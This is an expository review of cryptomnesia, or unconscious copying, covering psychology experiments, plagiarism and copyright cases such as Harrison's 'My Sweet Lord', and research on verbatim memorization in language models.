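A simpler account does without clues about the source. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* proposed that people judge an idea only by how strong its memory is. On average, ideas that people produce themselves leave the strongest memories, a partner's ideas leave weaker ones, and new ideas are the weakest. If *x* is the strength of an idea when it comes to mind, people compare it with two thresholds:

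- *x* above *C*<sub>own</sub>: "I thought of it"
- *x* between *C*<sub>old</sub> and *C*<sub>own</sub>: "my partner thought of it"
- *x* below *C*<sub>old</sub>: "it is new"

In this model, people copy in the recall-own task when a partner's idea is unusually strong in memory, and in the generate-new task when an old idea is so weak that it seems new. Marsh and Landau found support for this in 1995. They measured how quickly people recognized letter strings as words, which they took as a sign of memory strength. People responded faster to words they later copied than to words they didn't. They also responded faster to words they copied in the recall-own task than in the generate-new task, as the model predicts.

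The results on improvement are the main problem for this account. Imagining an idea and improving it raise correct recall by the same amount, so they should strengthen the memory about equally. The account would then predict equal amounts of copying, but only improvement increases copying in the recall-own task. Perfect and Stark conclude that memory strength can't explain that task, though they accept that it fits the generate-new results. In the generate-new task, either imagining or improving an idea should make it easier to recognize as old.

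The model also has trouble explaining the effect of delay. If memories only fade, fewer of a partner's ideas should be strong enough to pass the upper threshold after a week, yet people claimed three times as many. The model can accommodate this with the extra assumption that people also lower their threshold. Hollins and colleagues point to two further problems. First, the thresholds stay the same whichever person's ideas someone is trying to recall, so the model doesn't explain why the aim of the search has even a slight effect on what comes to mind. Second, the model implies that, among the answers that come to mind, people should claim their partner's more readily than new ones, because the partner's are stronger. But a day later, participants claimed about 17 percent of the new answers that came to mind and only 8 percent of their partner's, apparently because they could remember enough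 about the partner's answers to reject them. After a week the averages are much closer, at 27 and 29 percent, so this evidence is clearest at the short delay.

Hollins and colleagues don't think source monitoring is a sufficient explanation by itself either, because it doesn't explain which ideas come to mind. Marsh and Landau, for example, found that people copied common and rare words equally often, and took this as evidence against source monitoring because people are usually better at identifying the source of rare words. But the two effects could have cancelled out if fewer rare words came to mind in the recall task, or if people checked the source of more common ones. Guessing also has to be part of any explanation, since the simulation by Lange and Hollins reproduced the recall-own errors without any memory of the partner's actions. But guessing cannot easily explain the effect of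 improvement, because people had no reason to guess improved ideas more often than imagined ones unless working on them had changed what they remembered.

### Remembering which ideas came from a chatbot

All of these experiments involve copying from people, or from a computer that finds words in a puzzle. Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people also lose track of which ideas came from a chatbot. Their 184 participants lived in the United States and Britain, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. They wrote each idea as one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about it. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences, and used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, for the rest. When using the chatbot for ideas, they could only paste in its text and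 delete parts of it, so the words came from the model.

This produced four combinations, depending on whether the idea and the sentence were made with AI. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, then did the same for the sentence itself. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

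| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when they had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea. They then mistook the idea for their own more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They also didn't notice the problem. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves, and they were slightly less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

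This is what the experiments on improvement would lead one to expect, because putting someone else's idea into a sentence takes some of the same mental work as having the idea. Simple forgetting is not enough to explain it. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model in which people either remember the source of an idea, with probability *s*, or guess, choosing "AI" with probability *β*. The chance of being right about an AI idea that they recognize is then

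*s* + (1 − *s*)*β*

Across all four combinations, the researchers estimated *s* at 0.39 and *β* at 0.43 for ideas, which gives about 65 percent correct. If people remembered nothing about the source (*s* = 0), they would still be right 43 percent of the time. The observed 37.7 percent is lower than that, which suggests that having written the sentence somehow led people towards the wrong answer.

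The test itself may be part of the reason. It showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, and 58 percent said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. Someone who recognized their own style could reasonably assume the idea was theirs too. This is still a source monitoring error, but people might make fewer such errors if they saw the idea in its original form. Zindulka and colleagues argue that style can't explain the results for sentences, because in other studies people correctly distinguish AI text from human text only 50 to 55 percent of the time. But the participants in those studies were not judging their own writing, which is probably easier to recognize.

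The University of Bayreuth's press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes accuracy as falling to 37.7 percent after seven days. The experiment included only one memory test, so some of this confusion may have been present from the start. The results show that people often claim a chatbot's ideas as their own after developing them. Because no participants worked with a human partner, the results don't show whether people do this more often with a chatbot's ideas than with another person's.

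## Surveys, case reports and court findings outside the laboratory

Most of the laboratory experiments used short material, such as words, brief ideas and sketches, and tested people within about a week. Outside the laboratory, writers and musicians sometimes seem to reproduce whole stories or songs they encountered years earlier. The evidence comes from self-reports, a few literary disputes and copyright trials. Investigators had to work out afterwards what these people had read or heard.

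### What people report about themselves

Defeldre (2005) asked 202 undergraduates to describe times when they had copied an idea and only later realized it, and 109 (54 percent) did. Of these, 72 (36 percent of all the students) thought they had created something new and later found that it was old. The other 37 described what Taylor called partial cryptomnesia, such as telling a joke to the person they had heard it from. The students had most often copied when writing poetry or prose (27 cases) or tunes and lyrics (15), but they also mentioned jokes and a cocktail recipe. Timothy Perfect summarizes the results in a chapter of *Copié* (2009), a conference volume on plagiarism from the Pôle universitaire européen de Bruxelles Wallonie.

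Like Kellogg's figures, these percentages are shares of people rather than of ideas. They also leave out unnoticed copying. As Perfect points out, the other 93 students may never have copied, or may never have found out. Some of the 109 may have believed they had copied when they hadn't. Someone who writes a tune and later hears a similar one can't easily tell whether they had heard it before and forgotten it or had never heard it.

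Sometimes another person discovers the copying, and the two disagree about what happened. *Students' experiences of unconscious plagiarism* (Carroll and Perfect, 2002) describes a postgraduate who accused his supervisor of publishing the entire research plan for his PhD. The supervisor said she had suggested the idea at their first meeting. The student agreed that they had discussed several ideas then but, as he remembered it, he worked out how to apply a particular psychological method to his question much later.

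Both researchers had similar disputes of their own. Perfect once asked a PhD student for her latest results to use in a talk, and she at first refused because the idea was hers. Carroll showed a draft chapter to a new PhD student, who accused her of stealing the ideas in it.

The experiments on improvement suggest that a student who spends months developing a supervisor's suggestion could easily come to think of it as their own. But the supervisor has probably worked on the idea too and could make the same mistake. We also have these stories mainly from the supervisors. Without notes from the first meeting, we can conclude only that at least one person, student or supervisor, sincerely remembers it wrongly. Studies of twins have found the same kind of disagreement about childhood memories, with both twins claiming that an unusual event, such as falling into a river, happened to them.

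The students were confident enough to risk their careers, whereas people who copy in the laboratory are often unsure. In one of Brown and Murphy's experiments, participants rated every answer they had copied in the recall-own task as a guess, but they had been required to fill in a complete list. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003) dropped this requirement in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*. Participants were less confident about copied answers than about correct ones, but they still rated a large proportion of the copied answers as highly certain. They also remembered less detail about copied answers, though for a considerable number of them they confidently remembered at least one detail of the experience. People in real disputes could therefore plausibly be both certain and mistaken.

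### Helen Keller's story and Vita Sackville-West's poem

Stevenson, in *Cryptomnesia and Parapsychology* (1983), proposed that before we attribute a work to unconscious copying, it should correspond in detail to an earlier work, and there should be evidence that the person had encountered that earlier work, not merely that it existed. He investigated claims of past lives and messages from the dead. Forgotten reading is an obvious rival explanation for such claims, so he had a reason to demand strong evidence of it. But the same two requirements make sense for literature and music.

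Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, wrote "The Frost King" in 1891, when she was 11. She sent it to Michael Anagnos, the head of the Perkins School for the Blind, who published it in the school's alumni magazine. The next year, someone noticed that it closely resembled "The Frost Fairies", a story from Margaret Canby's 1874 book. Keller later wrote that the two were so alike in thought and language that someone must have read Canby's story to her. At least some lines matched, so coincidence is very unlikely.

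Neither Keller nor her teacher, Anne Sullivan, could remember the story. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?*, an investigation found that Keller had spent a summer a few years earlier with Sullivan's mentor, Sophia Hopkins, and Keller said she had heard it there. The school questioned her before a panel of four blind and four sighted people, who split evenly on whether she had copied knowingly. Anagnos, her friend, broke the tie in her favour.

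In 1980 the biographer Joseph Lash gave a different account, based partly on new evidence from one of Keller's teachers. Lash argued that Sullivan had read the story to Keller recently. Keller often paraphrased stories in her letters, so she may have written "The Frost King" as another paraphrase, which Sullivan then submitted without seeing a problem. In both accounts, Keller had encountered the story and reproduced much of it. But if Lash is right, she may have known the source as she wrote, and the copying would then not have been unconscious.

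Vita Sackville-West's case is much better documented. In 1949 she published a poem in the *Poetry Review* and almost immediately noticed that it was nearly identical to one by Clifford Dyment. Of the 100 words in the first published version of Dyment's poem, 88 appeared in hers, in almost the same order. Sackville-West didn't remember having seen Dyment's poem. But Dyment had a letter from November 1944 in which she praised it, after receiving a book of his poems for review.

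This rules out coincidence and proves exposure. Sackville-West thought she had written the poem in 1942 or 1943, possibly before Dyment published his, but she had no memory of composing it. As Stevenson points out, she also didn't recognize Dyment's poem as her own when she praised it in 1944. Theft seems unlikely, since she had told Dyment in writing how much she liked his poem, and he could be expected to recognize it.

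Even so, the poem may not have come from her memory. Two people who studied the case suggested that she had copied it out because she liked it, left off Dyment's name, and later found it in her own handwriting. Sackville-West denied making a copy and couldn't find one in the notebook where she sometimes wrote out other people's poems. Taylor also favoured careless filing as the explanation for the copied poem in *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism*. If that happened here, she was wrong about who wrote the poem, but she had its words in writing. The case would then not be evidence of whether people can unknowingly reproduce a hundred words from memory, which is what a comparison with regurgitation in models requires.

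There is little evidence that people unconsciously copy long passages word for word. Plagiarism Today argues that nobody can copy a paragraph this way, because a memory good enough to retain so much detail would also retain the source. The experiments don't establish this, since they mostly tested short answers. People do learn poems by heart, and they can remember something after forgetting where it came from. Stevenson describes a young woman who reported messages from a dead woman called Blanche Poynings. The factual details came from a historical book that the young woman later admitted having seen as a child. She had apparently retained them for more than twelve years, including at least 23 names, mostly of little-known people. The case concerns names and facts rather than the wording of a passage.

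### George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord"

Music provides a stronger case of copying something long. "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962, repeats one short phrase four times and then another four times. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", first recorded in 1970, repeats the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a new passage in place of the fourth. In both songs, the second phrase has a grace note (an extra ornamental note) the second time it occurs.

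The owner of "He's So Fine" sued, and Judge Owen decided the case without a jury in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976). Exposure was easy to show, because the song had topped the American charts for five weeks in 1963 and was a hit in Britain for seven weeks. Harrison admitted having heard it at the time.

To rule out coincidence, Owen relied on expert testimony. Neither phrase was new, but all the experts agreed that the sequence of repetitions was highly unusual, and even Harrison's own expert, Harold Barlow, had never seen it in another song. This testimony serves roughly the same purpose as a control group in an experiment.

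The grace note resembles the shared design flaws in the experiment with engineering students, because two composers are unlikely to independently add the same ornament in the same place. Charles Cronin, who comments on music copyright disputes for a George Washington University website, thinks Owen gave the note too much weight. Harrison left it out of his own later recording. Cronin also disputes Owen's statement that the harmonies are identical, because Harrison used simpler chords and accompanied the second phrase differently.

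An apparent shared mistake can also mislead investigators. At a séance in 1874, a medium gave the age at death of a soldier named Abraham Florentine. Two newspapers had printed the same age, but Florentine's widow gave a different one, so it looked as though the medium had repeated the newspapers' mistake. Many years later, Stevenson checked the death certificate and found that the widow was wrong. The medium may still have read the newspapers, but a shared correct age is much weaker evidence of this than a shared mistake would be.

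The evidence that Harrison didn't copy deliberately comes mainly from his testimony. He said the song began backstage in Copenhagen, when he played two alternating chords and sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. It took its final form about a week later in a London studio, where the singer Billy Preston was recording it. Harrison couldn't remember when the exact notes had emerged, or whether he or Preston had thought of them. After questioning him at length, Owen concluded that neither man had been conscious of using "He's So Fine". Owen thought the combination of notes had appealed to Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked".

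Owen had no way to test this. He also thought that Preston, who must have known "He's So Fine" too, might have composed the second phrase and the grace note. This did not affect the legal result, but it means we don't know whose memory the copied notes came from. The court also did not need to establish whether the copying was unconscious, because Harrison would have been liable either way.

### Why lack of intent is no defence

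Plaintiffs in American copyright cases must prove copying, but they can rarely produce a witness or document that shows it. Courts therefore let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are substantially similar. Neither is usually enough alone, since most people who hear a song don't copy it, and two songs can be similar by chance. Some courts will infer access if the similarity is striking enough.

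Judge Learned Hand extended this reasoning to unconscious copying in 1924, in a case about an accompaniment by the composer Jerome Kern. Hand thought Kern had probably followed, without realizing it, something he had heard often not long before. Hand held that it was no excuse if a composer's "memory has played him a trick", because the composer had still used someone else's work.

Harrison's lawyers challenged this rule on appeal in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1983). They pointed out that the composers in earlier cases had encountered the original work shortly beforehand, whereas Harrison had heard "He's So Fine" about six years earlier. The appeals court replied that the gap didn't matter because the songs were so strikingly similar and Harrison admitted hearing the earlier one. It also refused to make innocence a defence. A person who takes someone else's property by mistake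 is still liable, and an exception for innocent copying would be hard to police because courts would have to determine what each defendant had been thinking. Innocence can still affect how much the defendant has to pay.

The lawyers also argued that the rule made copyright too much like patent law, under which an inventor can infringe a patent without knowing that the invention exists. The court disagreed, because copyright still protects independent creation. Harrison would not have infringed if he had written the same melody without ever hearing "He's So Fine." The same court had cleared a songwriter in 1940 even though the two songs were substantially identical. The theme was trite, the earlier song had received little publicity, and the trial judge believed the songwriter's claim never to have heard it.

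Jaeger (2008), in *Does That Sound Familiar?*, gives the example of a painter whose work resembles a picture that hung briefly in a local gallery. If the painter never saw the picture, there is no infringement. If the painter glanced at it a year earlier and then forgot it, the painter may be fully liable. The painter's experience of creating the work could be the same in both cases.

### Michael Bolton and the problem of weak evidence

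Harrison admitted hearing a famous song, but the singer Michael Bolton never admitted hearing the song a jury found he had copied. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and their label released it as a single in 1966, but it never reached the American top 100. In 1990 Bolton and Andrew Goldmark wrote a song with the same title. A jury found in 1994 that their song infringed the earlier song's copyright, which led to a $5.4 million award. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), an opinion that Cronin reprints.

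Much of the evidence of access concerned what Bolton might have heard as a teenager. He was 13 in 1966, lived in Connecticut and already loved rhythm and blues. Disc jockeys testified that they had played the song on radio and television, including on programmes that may have reached his area. Ronald Isley testified that Bolton had told him in 1988, "I have all his stuff." In Bolton's defence, three experts on rhythm and blues said they had never heard of the song, and Bolton produced copies of *TV Guide* suggesting that the programmes had not aired in Connecticut.

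The evidence also included a tape of the songwriting session, on which Bolton asked Goldmark whether they were writing Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". The trial judge thought the jury could reasonably infer that Bolton had recognized something familiar and named the wrong source. If so, he made a source monitoring error. But the titles share the word "wonderful", and the new song may simply have reminded Bolton of one he knew. He was also stopping to ask where an idea came from, which the experiments suggest people should do to avoid copying.

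The case for similarity rested on a combination of five elements, including the way the title phrase was sung and the fade at the end. None could be protected by itself, but the jury accepted that the combination was distinctive. Bolton's expert conceded that he had not found the combination in any earlier song. The Isley Brothers had shown access and similarity, which created a presumption of copying, so Bolton and Goldmark had to prove independent creation. Their evidence included the tape and their history as songwriters, but it didn't persuade the jury.

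The appeals judges called the evidence of access weak and said they might not have reached the same verdict, but they upheld it because a reasonable jury could have reached it. The case is therefore important as a statement of the law but poor evidence that Bolton unconsciously copied the song. Cronin suggests that listeners might instead hear a legitimate homage to the Isley Brothers, which would be ordinary influence.

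### Criticism from memory research

Jaeger accepts that memories can affect what people create without their knowing it, and cites research on implicit memory. For example, a patient known as H.M., who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery, got better at a puzzle that he didn't remember having tried. Jaeger objects to the law punishing people for this influence. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter people from copying when they don't know they are doing it, but it may discourage them from creating anything. Jaeger proposes making unconscious copying a defence, with courts presuming that copying was deliberate unless the defendant shows otherwise.

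That would be fairer to someone like Harrison if he told the truth, but it would make the result depend on the state of mind that the appeals court thought too hard to prove. It also assumes that the court has correctly found copying. Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the distinction between copying and independent creation relies on outdated ideas about memory and creativity. If people can't tell by introspection whether a melody came from a forgotten song, their testimony can't settle the question, and a judge or jury is even less able to tell.

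Similarity doesn't prove copying, even when the songwriter had heard the earlier song. Suppose that 10,000 songwriters have heard a hit and that ten of them unconsciously reuse its melody. If one in a thousand of the others comes up with a similar melody by chance, about ten more songs will resemble the hit. A court that inferred copying from access and similarity would be wrong in about half of these twenty cases.

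A more unusual melody is less likely to recur by coincidence, so the inference of copying is stronger for Harrison than for Bolton. But to estimate the probability of copying, a court would need to know how often songwriters copy unconsciously and how often they produce the same melody by chance. Experimenters get the chance rate from a comparison group. Courts can't easily do the same, because songwriters who had never heard a number-one hit would be hard to find, so they rely on experts' impressions.

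### Why known cases do not give a rate

Court cases can't supply the missing rate of unconscious copying, because we would need that rate to judge how many of their findings are correct. Even if every finding were correct, we would still not know how many copies go unnoticed. If *N* is the number of works people produce, *r* the share that contain unconscious copying, and *d* the share of those copies that come to light, the number of known cases is

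*k* = *N* × *r* × *d*

Suppose we knew of ten cases among a million songs. If every copy had been discovered, the rate would be one song in 100,000. If only one copy in a thousand had been, it would be one song in a hundred. We don't have a good figure for *d*, and *N* is uncertain too, because most of what people write is never published.

The copies that people discover are also unlikely to be typical. People notice a close copy of a famous song more easily than a borrowed line from an obscure one, and they have more reason to sue when the copy makes a lot of money, as "My Sweet Lord" did. An experimenter, by contrast, counts every repeated answer, even a single word such as "canary". Most unconscious copying may therefore not involve long or distinctive material, even though the best-known cases do.

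Some known cases may not be unconscious copying. People caught plagiarizing have a reason to say they forgot the source, and Plagiarism Today reports that many have said so falsely. Defeldre's students had less reason to lie, since nobody had accused them, but they could only report the copies they had found.

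## Training experiments on what makes a model memorize, and how human memory differs

Researchers who train a language model themselves know everything in its training data, whereas nobody can list every song George Harrison had heard by 1970. They can also add a passage to the data, choose how often it appears, and train a second model without it. The second model serves as a control, which courts don't have. If it also produces the passage, the first model's output doesn't show that it memorized the passage.

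### Passages that appear only once

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used this method with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and saved many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They took a checkpoint and trained two copies of it further, one on the original data and one on that data with new passages inserted. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages published after the developers collected Pythia's data. The researchers also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order. To test a model, they gave it 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced.

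The researchers also looked at text that Pythia had memorized in its original training. In the largest model they used, with 6.9 billion parameters, 94 percent of the memorized passages had appeared at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6 percent were rarer, so the model might have memorized some of them after a single exposure, but the researchers found other explanations when they read them. More than half (54 percent) were standard templates in which the prompt usually supplied the part that varied. Another 21 percent differed only in punctuation or spacing from text that appeared elsewhere, so an exact search had undercounted them. The rest followed a pattern, such as a number sequence (17 percent), or combined common phrases in a way that the prompt determined (8 percent). Sometimes a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the passage could already produce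 it.

Huang and colleagues then tested single exposure by inserting a passage once and checking the model every ten steps. Each training step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples, so a passage has less influence in a larger batch. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, or fewer than ten words. It reproduced only about 5 tokens of the shuffled passages, which suggests that ordinary knowledge of English helped it reproduce the unshuffled text. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so one exposure would normally have had even less effect.

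Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion after studying two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They looked at passages that appeared once early in training, leaving out any that a compression program could shrink by more than a fifth, since those are easy to predict. Many of the passages the models memorized stayed memorized. Some disappeared from a model's output and came back at a later checkpoint without further training on them. Small random changes to the weights could also bring them back.

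But it is hard to be sure that a passage appeared only once. Duan and colleagues counted another text as a repeat only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the passage. Their published examples include a blog's disclaimer and a chat channel's automated help message, and text like this often exists in many slightly different versions. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, also concludes that apparent cases of single-exposure memorization are often templates or common patterns, though it says that very basic gaps in the evidence remain.

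However, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that large transformers, the type of network used in language models, could memorize a random sequence of zeros and ones after a single presentation. A model can't predict such sequences from general knowledge. After practice memorizing some sequences, the models also needed fewer presentations to memorize new ones. The 2024 result therefore applies to ordinary training of fairly small models, and much larger ones might need fewer repetitions.

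### Repetition, model size and training order

In ordinary training data, text that appears often also tends to be simple, so it is hard to tell whether frequency or simplicity makes a model memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by randomly choosing how many times to insert each text into the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted texts included book passages, invented biographies and test questions, and each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

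The models memorized more when a text appeared more often, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the training data. Passages from popular books were hardly easier to memorize than passages from unpopular ones when both appeared equally often. This suggests that a famous book is at risk of being memorized mainly because the web contains many copies of its text.

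How many copies it takes to detect memorization also depends on the test. In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, Wei and colleagues detected a difference in the model's probabilities for Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but a difference in verbatim recall only from 16. On some sets of test questions, even one copy improved the model's answers. A single exposure can therefore affect a model's answers without being enough for it to reproduce the text.

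The timing of exposure matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training.

Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, measured how one exposure to a text affected OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model. Loss is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The loss on an inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 in the first 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The average probability the model gave each correct token therefore rose from about 6.5 percent to 8.4 percent, then fell back to about 8 percent, which is far too low for the model to recite the text.

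Weak traces like this can last. Potts compares a model to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. Long after a Pythia model had trained on five groups of texts, its average loss on each group still matched the order in which it had received them, with the most recent group lowest. The original Pythia researchers had found no such pattern, and Potts suggests this was because they counted only perfect reproductions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also questions whether such a strict test is reliable. It found that much of the memorization in Pythia models happens early in training, whereas Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorize newly inserted passages better. These findings could both be true if the model memorizes the most heavily repeated text early and then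 becomes better at memorizing the rest.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much information a model can store. To do this, they had to separate memorizing from good prediction. A model that correctly answers "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" may have memorized the answer or calculated it. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If *p* is the probability that the trained model gives to a text *x*, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's probability, the amount memorized in bits is

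log<sub>2</sub> max(*p*(*x*), *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)) − log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)

For example, if a text takes 200 bits to specify using the reference model but only 50 using the trained model, the trained model has memorized 150 bits. If the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the trained model, the trained model has memorized nothing by this measure.

Random strings contain no general patterns to learn, so everything a model retains from them is memorized. Morris and colleagues trained small models on larger and larger sets of random strings until the amount retained stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate based on made-up facts was about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4.

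A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is very small compared with the amount of training data. One of Meta's Llama models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that capacity it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, whereas a single coin toss contains one bit. It therefore can't memorize more than a tiny fraction of its data word for word, and the experiments on repetition indicate which fraction.

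Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had removed all duplicates. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it almost exactly matched the share for passages outside the training data. At that point, every successful extraction came from good prediction rather than memorization. Extraction from commercial models may still involve memorization, because the web is full of duplicates. But the result shows why a test of memorization needs a comparison with text from outside the training data, for the same reason that Brown and Murphy needed people who had not attended the first session.

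### Near-copies and paraphrases

Most of these experiments count exact copies, but people quote loosely and websites edit what they reprint. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They inserted 100-token passages and altered versions of them into the training data of four small models. They tested how well each model's probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones left out of training. If ten near-copies have the same effect as six exact copies, each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

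Across the four models, a near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens changed contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. With half the tokens changed, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. The table gives more detailed results for one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Difference from the original passage | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
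| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase written by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Preserving a passage's meaning helps a model memorize it a little, but much less than preserving its words. A version with 15 random tokens in it contributed more to memorization than any of the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases made much more sense. The paraphrases that contributed most also kept the most original wording.

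Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages with about 1,000 exact copies in a dataset whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. They estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies. This is one reason to doubt claims that a model memorized a passage after seeing it once.

The preference for wording may be weaker in larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more and more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were small and that they only continued training existing models.

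### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided memorized text into three categories named after everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite quotations they have learned through repetition, reconstruct a passage by remembering its general pattern and filling in the gaps, and sometimes recollect a fragment they encountered only once. The researchers applied these labels to all the text that Pythia models could reproduce when given 32 tokens and asked for the next 32.

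Memorized text counts as recited if it has at least six duplicates in the training data. Text that repeats itself ("Go Go Go") or contains a rising sequence of numbers counts as reconstructed, and everything else counts as recollected. Recited text was always the majority. Recollected text rose from 4.49 percent of memorized text in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 11.34 percent in the largest, with 12 billion.

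Prashanth and colleagues used properties such as the number of duplicates and the rarity of the words to predict which passages a model would memorize. Their predictions were better when they treated the three categories separately. This shows that different factors affect memorization in each category, but it doesn't show that people and models remember in the same way.

The comparison works best for recitation, since repetition helps both people and models learn a text word for word. The rules for reconstruction are too narrow. Someone who continues "1, 2, 3" with "4" isn't remembering a passage. In a better example from Potts, a person learning rhyming song lyrics may need to memorize only a few key words, because the rhyme and the sense determine many of the others. Huang and colleagues found something similar in models. While a model was reproducing a memorized passage, they replaced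 parts of its internal representation of the prompt with parts from unrelated text. Some of the following tokens changed, but others stayed the same, so the model was apparently producing those by ordinary prediction. A single passage can therefore be partly memorized and partly reconstructed. The title of a conference talk, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, describes a more extreme possibility.

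Recollection is the weakest comparison. People recollect an occasion, such as reading a line on a train. For the model, recollection is only the category left after removing the other two, and much of it consists of legal and religious texts, which one would expect to appear often. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has memorized small differences between versions, such as two translations of a prayer. If so, these passages are closer to recitation than to a memory of a single event.

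None of the three labels describes unconscious copying, because a person who recites a quotation usually knows they are quoting, and a person who recollects a fragment remembers encountering it.

### Effects of repetition, delay and a single exposure

Repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, but it can make people less likely to copy unconsciously. Perfect and Stark's participants, for example, most often repeated the ideas they had not gone over again, though Rainsford's results suggest that music may be an exception. Unconscious copying of verbal material seems to depend on a memory strong enough to bring an idea to mind but too weak for the person to recognize it, whereas a model needs only a strong memory of a text to regurgitate it.

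Forgetting also has opposite effects on copying in people and models. Hollins and colleagues found that people copy more after a week, because they get worse at rejecting other people's answers. A model becomes less likely to reproduce a text as it trains on other material, apart from the cases that Duan and colleagues describe. Time alone has no effect on a model, because its weights stay fixed once developers stop training it. The same prompt gives the passage the same probability a year later.

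A person can unconsciously copy an idea after hearing it once, as Brown and Murphy's participants did with "canary". In a model, the effect of a single exposure depends on whether the text is in the training data or in the prompt. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tasks and supplied all the material in the prompt. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order. Every model could repeat 20 without a mistake, and the models were nearly perfect on the other tasks too.

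This doesn't contradict the single-exposure experiments, because the prompt remains available to the model while it answers. The people had to answer after the material disappeared from the screen. The models' task was more like copying from a page, so their scores don't measure how well they retain training data.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make models forget as people do, but the models made different errors. When told to imitate a person with limited memory, the models gave wrong digit lists that had the right length 87 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people. The models typically changed a digit or two in the middle and got the rest right. People who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the models. A model can therefore match people's average score without its memory working like a person's, and the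 same caution applies to comparing copying rates.

### Memory for wording and for gist

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a paraphrase helps a model memorize the original wording. A model could retain the idea in a paraphrase very well and still get a low score. Their results therefore don't confirm that models keep the words while people keep the gist, as Jung's typical copier does by retelling a story in new words.

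Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on several paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. The models could still supply facts about the people. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the larger model did better if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies, as long as the biographies appeared often enough. Varied wording seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve in a new context. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals.

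So models can retain content without its wording, and the contrast with people comes partly from what researchers measure. Psychologists usually count a repeated idea as copying even if the words are different, but in most studies of models, researchers look for matching strings.

### Whether a model can be wrong about its source

People can use source monitoring to judge where an idea came from, but a language model can produce text without any such check. Neither its weights nor the preceding tokens include a list of the documents that made the next token likely.

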